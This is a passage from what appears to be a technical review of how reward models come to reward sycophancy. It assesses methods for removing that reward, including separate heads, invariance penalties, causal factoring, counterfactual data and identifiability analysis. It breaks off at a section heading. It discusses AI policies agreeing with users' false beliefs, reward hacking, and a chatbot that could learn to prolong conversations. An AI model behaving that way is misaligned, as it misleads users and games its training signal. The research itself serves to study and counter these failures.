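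Each $f_i$ is one of the scores, and each $g_i$ is its weight for that prompt. An attribution therefore applies to only one prompt. For example, accuracy might contribute most to the reward when a user asks about antibiotics, but warmth might contribute most when she mentions a quarrel with her pharmacist.

There is some evidence that scoring qualities separately changes how a reward model works internally. The *reward-lens* library ranks the parts of a network by how much each adds to the reward. In Skywork, a reward model that outputs a single score, the ten highest-ranked parts were nearly the same whether the comparisons tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, with an average overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ArmoRM, which scores qualities separately, the averages were between 0.50 and 0.58. But separate scores help with sycophancy only if one of them measures agreement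 with the user. Otherwise agreement influences several scores with other names, and changing a single weight can't remove its effect.

Developers can also have a judge model score responses against the criteria in a written rubric, then train the policy on those scores. This makes it easy to add a criterion, but the wording determines what the policy learns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this risk by asking Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the supportiveness rubric penalised challenging the user's position.

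The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO for 1,000 steps. For each of 20 values, one run used a rubric that rewarded the value and another used one that rewarded its opposite. Rewarding the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, with an average of 39.9% compared with 36.9%. Supportiveness had the largest gap, about six points. The average gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training ended.

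The effect of an ordinary rubric is probably smaller than that three-point gap suggests, because the comparison is with a rubric that rewards the opposite value. With a neutral judge the figure was 37.9%, about two points lower than when the value was rewarded. The researchers had also searched for values likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment still shows that a component named "supportiveness" can reward agreement without its name showing it. A developer who split the reward into such components and removed the one labelled "agreement" would leave the reward for agreement inside "supportiveness" in place.

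### Discovering the qualities instead of naming them

A list of qualities written in advance leaves out any that its writers didn't think of, so several teams have tried to find the qualities automatically, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to express a vector from inside a model as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a larger set. Because only a few features are active for any one text, researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

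Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied the method to seven preference datasets. They turned each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They then subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and the team kept only descriptions that matched the feature's behaviour on new pairs. They regressed people's choices on the features, controlling for length. On average, the features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance.

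Of the highlighted features, the closest to flattery is one in Community Alignment for framing things optimistically and omitting criticism, which raised a response's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. Expressing a critical stance, which the researchers describe as an anti-sycophantic feature, lowered the chance of winning in Community Alignment but raised it among Reddit users. However, optimism isn't the same as agreement, since an optimistic reply to someone who is sure her business will fail contradicts her.

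The method is also poorly suited to finding agreement with the user. Agreement depends on both the prompt and the response, but the embeddings covered only the response. (Adding the prompt had not improved predictions.) The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, which excluded many of the cases where sycophancy is easiest to define. The lack of a clear agreement feature in the highlighted results is therefore weak evidence that people don't reward agreement.

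*Dataset Featurization* (2025) automatically discovers the features for a compositional preference model. It fits a linear model to 50 discovered features, and in HH-RLHF one of the largest weights is −0.215, for a response that "implies a misunderstanding". Raters may have been penalizing the model for correcting a user's misunderstanding or for misunderstanding the request. The weight doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone would have to read the responses to find out.

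Other researchers look for features inside the reward model itself. One motive, given in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, is to verify that the model rewards honesty and not sycophancy. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, describe SAFER, which compares the features active on chosen and rejected responses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) highlights features for analytical content and for ethical considerations such as privacy. *SparseRM* (2025) reports a feature more closely related to agreement. The features that best predicted preferences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, included one for "negation or disagreement" and one for untrue remarks. But a truthful answer to such a question often has to deny something, so the first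 feature may track denial in general rather than disagreement with the user.

The *reward-lens* paper reports a direction for agreement. Its author named this quality in advance rather than discovering it, and derived the direction by contrasting examples that differ in agreement. In Skywork, the agreement direction had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the direction that determines the reward, the highest of six qualities tested. Adding it to the model's internal activations raised the reward by about one point per unit. The author proposes splitting the reward with a sparse autoencoder as a future experiment.

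There are reasons to doubt this apparent reward for agreement. The confidence and hedging directions both raised Skywork's reward, by 0.77 and 0.71 points per unit, even though the two qualities are close to opposites. All six directions may share something unrelated to their names, such as general fluency. The second measurement also adds little to the first, since the increase in reward was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine similarity for all six. When Skywork scored sycophantic responses against alternatives, it strongly penalised the sycophantic ones, but that test used only two pairs, so its result is no firmer.

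Eldagla and colleagues found that the direction for a named quality also depends on which model writes the examples. They gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting examples of six qualities, and computed a direction for each quality from each model's examples. The two directions for the same quality had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, and for repetition the similarity was −0.25. Random variation can't explain these differences, because directions computed from two halves of one model's examples were very similar. The six qualities did not include agreement, but its direction probably also depends on who writes the examples.

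### How an attribution can mislead

Each of these methods can predict choices well and still give the wrong weight to agreement. Suppose nobody had scored warmth in the worked example, and every agreeing response in the data was warm and every correction curt. The regression would attribute the reward for warmth to agreement, giving agreement a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.4. A developer who removed that term would also remove the reward for warmth, and would expect the correction to win by 0.8 when the true margin is 0.2. Sharma and colleagues' test of hiding one quality at a time is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only qualities on their list. Scoring every quality doesn't fully solve the problem either, because when two qualities nearly always occur together, many different sets of weights may fit the data.

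The scores themselves may be wrong. A judge might add half a point for accuracy whenever a response agrees with the user. The rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 would then fit perfectly with weights of 0.8 for accuracy, 0.6 for warmth and zero for agreement. The attribution would show no sycophancy, yet a policy trained only on the accuracy and warmth scores would still get more reward for telling the user to take her antibiotics. Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2 as the labeller, so the results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model. But both models had been trained on human preferences and could share a bias. Using human judges wouldn't fully solve the problem, because in the misconceptions experiment, crowd workers who couldn't look anything up became less reliable at preferring the truthful response as the misconceptions got harder.

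A single set of weights also describes an average person. If half the raters rewarded flattery and the other half punished it equally, the fitted weight on flattery would be near zero. Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual differences by splitting each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. In the Community Alignment dataset, dropping the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a second dataset, PRISM, they found no reliable benefit from including it. The method recovered strong individual preferences that they planted in PRISM's data, but it could have missed weaker ones. Movva and colleagues did find individual differences in Community Alignment, mainly over formatting. They estimate that 18% of annotators, unlike the majority, prefer paragraphs to lists.

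Even a correct weight on a quality may not show why people preferred a response. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the annotators were rejecting irrelevant material rather than environmentalism. A reward model could instead learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant. A weight on agreement could mislead in the same way if people were choosing confident answers and those answers happened to agree with them.

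An exact split of a reward model's score among its internal parts need not show which parts would change the score if altered. To test this, *reward-lens* replaced each part's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and measured the change in reward. The parts that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed the reward most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 across three comparisons in Skywork and about zero across three in ArmoRM. On one pair, the last layers contributed most to Skywork's score, but replacing their outputs barely changed it, while replacing the output of part of the first layer changed it by about 30 points. Three comparisons per model are too few to establish how often this happens.

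The more direct test is to edit the preference data and retrain the reward model. Movva and colleagues did this with a feature for refusing requests, which Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked even when the request was harmful. They reversed up to 1,000 of the choices in which the feature was strongest. After retraining, accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and other scores stayed within the margin of error. An equivalent test for agreement would reverse the choices in which people preferred a sycophantic response to a correct one, then check that the new reward model still favours agreement with users who are right.

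## Learning the unwanted part as a separate component

One way to remove an unwanted quality from a reward model's score is to give the model a separate part for that quality during training, then discard that part before training the policy. Researchers first did this for response length, which reward models often favour and a program can count. Agreement is harder to isolate because it depends on the prompt as well as the response.

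### Two heads for length

Instead of the single set of weights that an ordinary reward model applies to its final internal vector, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used two, called heads. One head gives a quality reward $r_Q$ and the other a length reward $r_L$, and their sum has to predict which response people chose. That requirement alone would not separate them, so the team added a decorrelation loss:

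$$D = \big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses. $D$ reaches its minimum of −1 when the length reward follows length perfectly and the quality reward is uncorrelated with it. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the full loss is

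$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w) - r_Q(y_l) - r_L(y_l)\big) + \lambda_L\,(D_w + D_l) + \lambda_O\,\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

$D_w$ and $D_l$ are the decorrelation losses for chosen and rejected responses. The last term pushes the quality weights $W_Q$ and the length weights $W_L$ towards being perpendicular. Setting the quality weights to zero would satisfy both penalties, so the researchers normalised the weights to rule that out. After training the reward model, they dropped the length head and trained the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

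The model was trained on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01. Accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though people had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

The accuracy results are mixed when split by length. On pairs where people chose the longer response, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. On pairs where they chose the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across responses to many different prompts. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt. Another is that longer responses are often better, and the exceptions are hard to judge.

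At equal average lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated policies trained on the quality head above those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model had a tuned length penalty. Eight students who compared a sample of responses also preferred the policies trained on the quality head.

### Why agreement needs the prompt

Chen and colleagues left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. For sycophancy, the obvious change is to replace the length $\ell(y)$ with the endorsement score $A(x,y)$ from an agreement detector. The agreement head would then learn the part of the reward that correlates with $A$, and the developer would discard that head.

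However, when most users are right, a good reward should correlate with agreement. Suppose users are right on 80% of prompts, and each prompt has one agreeing and one contradicting response. Agreeing responses are then accurate 80% of the time and contradicting ones 20% of the time, so a reward for accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.6 with agreement. To bring this to zero, the quality head would have to subtract 0.6 from every agreeing response. Correcting the antibiotics user would then score 1.6 higher than agreeing with her, but agreeing with a user who is right would score only 0.4 higher than contradicting him. A slightly unreliable accuracy score could reverse that margin. Balancing the data so that users are wrong half the time would avoid the distortion, but someone would have to label which users are right.

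The reward can also be divided by what each part depends on. In 2025, Mao and colleagues proposed an information-theoretic split into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related reward, which depends on both the prompt and the response. This split is appealing because a response that scores well regardless of the prompt probably earns its score through style.

Averaging a reward over prompts shows roughly how such a split affects agreement. Suppose one user believes that antibiotics cure colds and another believes they don't, and each could receive a response saying that antibiotics work or one saying that they don't. Suppose also that the reward gives 0.8 for accuracy and 1.0 for agreement.

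| | "They work" | "They don't work" | Advantage of the true response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User believes they work | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| User believes they don't | 0 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| Average (prompt-free part) | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |

The prompt-free part gives the true response an advantage of 0.8, equal to the weight on accuracy. The remaining advantage is −1.0 for the mistaken user and +1.0 for the other, equal in size to the weight on agreement. A developer who discarded the prompt-free part as mere style would lose the reward for accuracy and keep the reward for sycophancy. Real data would not separate this cleanly, because the prompt-related part would also contain relevance to the question.

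The same response can agree with one user and correct another, so a component that sees only the response cannot tell the two cases apart. It could still detect praise such as "What a brilliant question", which is flattering whoever asked. A reward for such praise would show up in the prompt-free part. Separating it out would be useful, but the reward for endorsing a false claim would remain in the part that depends on the prompt.

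### Making the reward ignore a labelled attribute

Other methods don't give the unwanted attribute a head of its own. They train the reward model so that the attribute makes no difference to the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, state the goal as counterfactual invariance. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if an irrelevant attribute $Z$ had the value $z$. The reward is invariant if

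$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For example, if $Z$ is whether a response opens with a compliment, adding that compliment and changing nothing else should not affect the reward.

Checking this directly requires pairs of texts that differ only in $Z$, which are difficult to write. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a weaker condition, that the reward be statistically independent of $Z$, which is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

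$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid Z = 0),\, P(r \mid Z = 1)\big)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it compares the rewards of responses with and without the attribute. For an attribute with many values, such as length, the team sorts responses into bins and compares every pair of bins.

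The unconditional version of the penalty compares all responses with the attribute to all those without it, while the conditional version makes this comparison separately among chosen and among rejected responses. The choice of version matters when the attribute is more common in chosen responses, because responses with it should then get higher rewards on average, even from a model that ignores the attribute. The unconditional penalty works against this legitimate difference, much as the decorrelation loss works against accuracy when most users are right.

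To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers built 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, trained policies against them, and drew 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. That figure was 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

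The fall is less informative than it looks, because a prompt counts as a success even if 49 of its 50 responses contain the phrase. If each response independently had the same chance of containing the phrase, a policy that used it about 97% of the time would score roughly 20%, and one that used it more than 99% of the time would score 93%. The real change may have been much larger, but we can't tell from this measure.

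The user's suggested answer was also correct in every prompt, so the experiment measured whether the method could suppress "Yes, you are right" when it was true. The paper's main text gives no accuracy figures for this experiment, but another of its tests suggests that the conditional penalty can reduce accuracy. On film reviews, where the unwanted attribute was a topic such as music or acting, the conditional penalty lowered the accuracy of sentiment classification by about 14 to 16 percentage points on average, while the unconditional penalty raised it. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy.

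Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace the comparison of distributions with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another and is zero only when they are independent. Their method, DIR, was published in December 2025 and names sycophancy as one of three biases it targets. If $c$ is the reward model's prediction of which response people prefer and $b$ is a label for the unwanted attribute, the objective is

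$$\max\; I(c;\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(c;\, b)$$

The first term amounts to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, a small classifier learns to predict $b$ from the difference between the two responses' internal vectors. The penalty is how much better the classifier's predictions fit each pair's own label than labels from other pairs in the batch. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make these vectors less predictive of $b$. Unlike ODIN's loss, the penalty can detect nonlinear relationships, and it compares two responses to the same prompt.

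For the sycophancy test, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." into some of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. In the hardest settings, they added the phrase to the chosen response 70% of the time. They then measured how often each reward model picked the better response, first on unaltered test pairs and then with the phrase added to the worse response. The comparison included InfoRM, which needs no label for the unwanted attribute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes InfoRM as keeping information relevant to human preference and filtering out the rest.

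| Training pairs altered | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 → 83.1 | 86.0 → 86.6 | 87.5 → 85.1 |
| 40% | 84.4 → 82.6 | 86.3 → 87.2 | 87.4 → 88.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without the phrase and then with it. DIR lost little accuracy when the phrase appeared. It was also more accurate than the ordinary model on unaltered pairs in all three rows, so the penalty did not visibly reduce accuracy there. But the ordinary model lost only about two points in the first two rows, so there was little loss to prevent, and InfoRM was more accurate than DIR in the first row when the phrase was present.

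DIR may also have replaced one bias with its opposite. A model that ignored the phrase would score about the same with and without it. Li and colleagues report nine settings, including those where the phrase was no more common in chosen responses. In six of the nine, DIR was more accurate when the phrase marked the worse response, by up to 6.5 points. Some of this gap could be noise or a difference between the test examples. If the gap is real, the model had learned to penalize responses for saying "Yes, you are right", which would be a fault whenever the user is right.

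Penalising length and the phrase together protected less against sycophancy than penalising the phrase alone. With 40% of pairs altered, accuracy when the phrase was present was 84.4% with both penalties, 88.6% with only the phrase penalty and 82.6% with no penalty. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, the model with both penalties scored 70.0% and the ordinary model 67.3%.

### Separating the parts without labels

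DIR and the MMD penalty both need someone to specify in advance which attribute is unwanted and which responses have it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their model, CausalRM, converts the internal vector for a prompt and response into two smaller vectors. The reward depends only on the vector they call causal, $z^c$. The other, $z^{nc}$, is meant to hold everything that should not affect the reward.

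Three parts of the training produce the split:

- A decoder has to reconstruct the original vector from $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ together, so information that leaves one has to go into the other.
- A penalty on the amount of information in $z^c$ discourages it from carrying more than it needs to predict people's choices.
- A second reward head, the adversary, tries to predict those choices from $z^{nc}$, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

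The training therefore sorts information by whether it predicts what people choose. This works for separating out stylistic quirks unrelated to preference, but sycophancy is a problem because people do prefer it. If raters choose responses partly because the responses agree with them, agreement helps predict their choices and so belongs in $z^c$ by the method's criterion. Neither this method nor InfoRM can discard something people reward unless someone first specifies that it is unwanted.

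In the paper's test of "sycophantic bias", the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in HH-RLHF. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. The ordinary reward model was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 points lower than the same model trained and tested on clean data. CausalRM was 70.6% accurate, a drop of 1.7 points, and InfoRM was 66.8% accurate, a drop of 4.0. On clean data, CausalRM was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model, at 72.3% against 70.6%.

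The phrase announces an answer without endorsing the user's beliefs, so the experiment tests a verbal habit. The result is also hard to explain from the training objective. The phrase appears four times as often in chosen responses, so it predicts choice well and should end up in $z^c$. The limit on how much information $z^c$ can carry may have kept it out, but a phrase takes little information to represent. Until someone explains why CausalRM resisted the phrase, it is risky to assume that it would also resist a real preference for agreement.

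### Changing the training pairs

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and add training pairs in which the response with the unwanted attribute is the rejected one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, first used counterfactual pairs to measure five biases, including sycophancy. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. A language model rewrote a response to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the added sycophancy. Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps side effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, from counting as effects of sycophancy.

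People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges preferred it about 75 to 85% of the time. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data preferred it slightly less often than people did. These pairs still don't isolate agreement, since the sycophancy in the paper's sample rewrite is mostly praise. The rewrite tells a user that she is "absolutely right to ask" about exercise and calls her question insightful.

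The researchers used counterfactual data augmentation to reduce the biases. They looked for training pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen response over the biased one. The training signal is weaker than it could be because the chosen response was already better before the rewrite, so a model can often rank the pair correctly without noticing the flattery. Pairing a plain response with a flattering version of the same response would isolate the attribute.

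After this training, the models preferred biased versions less often for all five biases. On average, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. Accuracy on RewardBench, another general test of reward models, hardly changed. For sycophancy, however, disagreement with the raters rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this rise to overcorrection, since the models had preferred sycophantic responses less often than people did even before the training.

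That increase is small for a set of 100 questions. It also may not be a failure, because the measure treats the raters' majority as correct. If raters themselves favor sycophancy, a method that successfully removed the reward for it would have to disagree with them more often. Distinguishing that success from a new bias against friendly responses requires an outside standard, such as whether the user's claim was true, and questions about the merits of modern art don't provide one.

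*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that specifies the wanted qualities and never the unwanted ones. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites responses to improve or worsen one of them at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also takes two responses to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Neither response answers the unrelated question, so whatever still makes one score higher is presumably superficial.

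In the antibiotics example, if the agreeing and correcting responses are both placed under a question about repairing a bicycle, neither agrees with the user any more, because she has said nothing about antibiotics. These tied pairs can therefore teach the reward model to ignore a warm opening, but not to ignore agreement. The pairs that damage accuracy are more promising. If a rewrite turns the correction into a false reassurance, the model learns that the true version should score higher even though the false one agrees with the user. This would strengthen the reward for accuracy but leave any reward for agreement in place.

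Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. They mention sycophancy as an example of a spurious attribute, but their main results concern general quality, safety and mathematics.

### What each method requires and removes

The table compares the methods. "Held fixed" means what stays the same when training compares responses with and without the unwanted attribute.

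| Method | What someone must label | Held fixed | What training removes | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Length, which a program counts | Nothing | Correlation with length | None |
| Prompt-free split | Nothing | The response, as prompts vary | Whatever scores the same for any prompt, if discarded | Would miss agreement in the worked example |
| MMD penalty (Wang and colleagues) | The attribute in each response | Whether people chose the response, in the conditional version | Differences in reward linked to the attribute | Stock phrase, with users who are always right |
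| DIR (Li and colleagues) | Which response in a pair has the attribute | The prompt | Information about the attribute | Stock phrase, inserted at random |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing | Information that doesn't predict choices | Stock phrase that expresses no agreement |
| Counterfactual augmentation (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Responses that already show the bias | The rest of the rejected response, approximately | Preference for the rewritten style | Rewritten replies to opinions |
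| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | Qualities that should matter, listed by a language model | Other qualities, or both responses when the question changes | Differences that persist under an unrelated question | Not among the headline results |

Three of the four sycophancy tests insert a fixed phrase that a simple text search could find and delete, but sycophancy often has no such marker. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes responses that never state agreement but argue for the user's belief and omit the evidence against it. An agreement detector that reads both the prompt and the response could supply the label that DIR or the MMD penalty needs for such cases, but the detector's errors would then affect what the reward model learns to ignore.

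The small loss in general accuracy may not carry over to real agreement either. A reward model can ignore a randomly inserted phrase without losing accuracy, but agreement is a useful clue when users are usually right. To measure that loss, researchers would need to pair agreeing and contradicting responses that contain no stock phrases, both for users who are right and for users who are wrong, and report accuracy separately for the two groups.

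## When preference data determine the split

A developer who wants to remove the reward for agreement first has to know how large it is. Collecting more preference comparisons doesn't always reveal this, because two different splits of the reward can predict the same choices. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Comparisons come close to identifying the total reward of a response, but they often don't identify its components or their weights.

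### What comparisons leave open

The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, and developers could set a different one for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore show only how rewards differ between responses to the same prompt, and can't identify anything that adds the same amount to all of them.

The differences in reward are identifiable under three conditions, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) takes from causal inference. Each recorded choice must be the one the person would make when shown that pair. Nothing unrecorded may influence both which pairs people see and what they prefer. Every prompt and pair of responses must have some chance of appearing. No dataset covers all possible text, so in practice the last condition is weakened to require only that every combination of the qualities that matter occurs.

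The unknown constant is usually harmless. Ambiguity in a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, a general test given in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). A constant for each prompt passes this test in best-of-N selection and GRPO, which compare responses to the same prompt, and in KL-penalised training, where it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor. It fails the test when a method compares rewards across prompts, as ODIN's correlation penalty does.

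Comparisons of single responses don't determine a constant added to every reward, which can cause problems when developers train a policy on whole conversations. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step changes no preference between paths of equal length, but the agent now earns a point per step and gains by avoiding the goal. A chatbot trained on the sum of its rewards over a conversation could likewise learn to prolong the conversation or cut it short, depending on the constant. Comparisons of single responses also don't show how much later turns should count, which matters if correcting a user lowers approval somewhat now and earns trust later.

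Splitting the reward creates further ambiguity. Let $a$ be a response's accuracy and $g$ its agreement with the user, and suppose the reward is $0.8a + 0.4g$. The same reward can be written with different components:

$$0.8\,a + 0.4\,g = 0.6\,(a + g) + 0.2\,(a - g)$$

A method that learns its components from data could return either version. Suppose it returns the one on the right, and a developer notices that $a - g$ is related to agreement and drops that component. The remaining reward, $0.6(a + g)$, gives agreement more weight than before. Correcting the antibiotics user previously scored 0.4 higher than agreeing with her, but now the two responses tie.

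Any invertible mixing of the components leaves the total unchanged as long as the weights undergo the reverse mixing. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, point out that there are also trivial splits, in which every component is an equal share of the total, or one is the whole total and the rest are zero. They choose among splits by requiring that a policy pursuing one component collect little of the others. In a small grid world with a reward in each corner, asking for four components gave each corner its own. This criterion works poorly for sycophancy because, when users are usually right, a policy that pursues accuracy also collects most of the reward for agreement.

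*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that recovering the separate factors behind a dataset without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data. Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are active at once, and CausalRM assumes that the useful part of the representation carries little information, but nothing guarantees that these assumptions will single out agreement.

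Scoring accuracy and agreement directly, with a fact-checker and an agreement detector, fixes what $a$ and $g$ mean. This removes the mixing problem and leaves only the weights unknown.

### Users who are right and users who are wrong

Suppose people compare an accurate response with an inaccurate one, and the two are otherwise alike. If the user is right, the accurate response also agrees with her, so the log-odds of choosing it are the sum of the two weights. Say people choose it 77% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.2:

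$$w_{\text{accuracy}} + w_{\text{agreement}} = 1.2$$

If every user in the data is right, the data can determine only this sum. A weight of 1.2 on accuracy and zero on agreement fits perfectly, and so does the reverse. For the antibiotics user, however, the first fit scores the correction 1.2 higher than agreement, and the second scores it 1.2 lower.

Prompts from users who are wrong supply the missing equation, because there the accurate response contradicts the user. If people choose it 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.4:

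$$w_{\text{accuracy}} - w_{\text{agreement}} = 0.4$$

Adding the equations and halving gives 0.8 for accuracy, and subtracting and halving gives 0.4 for agreement. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity about the reward that the other leaves, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

Some questions about sycophancy don't require splitting the reward. The reward gap that Shapira and colleagues use depends only on the total reward. Here the gap is −0.4 when users are wrong, so weak optimisation would make the policy less sycophantic even though agreement has a positive weight. A developer needs the split to remove one part of the reward.

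The calculation also depends on people being somewhat inconsistent. If they always chose the accurate response, the data would show only that both log-odds are positive, and the agreement weight could lie anywhere between minus and plus the accuracy weight. Skalse and colleagues explain that the random variation in the Bradley-Terry model carries information about the size of differences, whereas perfectly consistent choices reveal only how the options rank. Knox and colleagues give the example of a gamble with even chances of a win and a loss of 10. Someone who always prefers the better outcome will rank the win above nothing and nothing above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11. A judge model that always returns the same verdict on a pair has the same problem, unless other qualities vary enough to show how much of them would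 offset a difference in agreement.

A less obvious assumption is that accuracy counts equally whether the user is right or wrong. Suppose people don't care about agreement, but give accuracy a weight of 1.2 when the user is right and 0.4 when she is wrong, perhaps because they often share her mistake and can't tell which response is accurate. They would produce the same log-odds. More data of this kind can't separate the two explanations, because no response can both be accurate and agree with a false belief, which is one of the combinations that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's condition requires.

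Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same question in three versions, where the user holds the true belief, the false belief or no view. The facts are equally hard to judge in each. With an agreement weight of 0.4, the log-odds should be 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. If the judges ignore agreement and just find the question hard, the three figures should be the same. The judges must be people other than the users, because the users' own beliefs would differ between versions.

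### Too few wrong users

Even when the data identify the weights in principle, the estimates may be poor. The table uses the example's weights and 10,000 comparisons, and its ranges come from the usual large-sample formula for log-odds.

| Comparisons where the user is wrong | 95% range for the agreement weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not determined |
| 10 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
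| 5,000 | 0.36 to 0.44 |

Ten such comparisons are too few to show even whether people reward agreement or punish it. Another 10,000 comparisons from users who are right would hardly narrow the range.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how such correlations affect reward models. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that scores truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated choices between these responses from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on the texts and choices alone, using datasets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They tested the models on new examples with the same correlation as the training data and on others in which the correlation was negative.

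| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer would get little warning from the first column of results, which barely falls. The second falls by almost seven points. Even a model trained without any correlation did about five points worse on the negatively correlated examples, so those examples were probably harder. The training correlation therefore accounts for only about half of the ten-point difference in the last row. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

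Optimisation makes this more serious because it favours high-reward responses whether or not they resemble the training data. If a policy finds responses that agree with the user but are inaccurate, those responses fall outside the range in which the training data made agreement and accuracy hard to tell apart.

### Attributes that nobody measured

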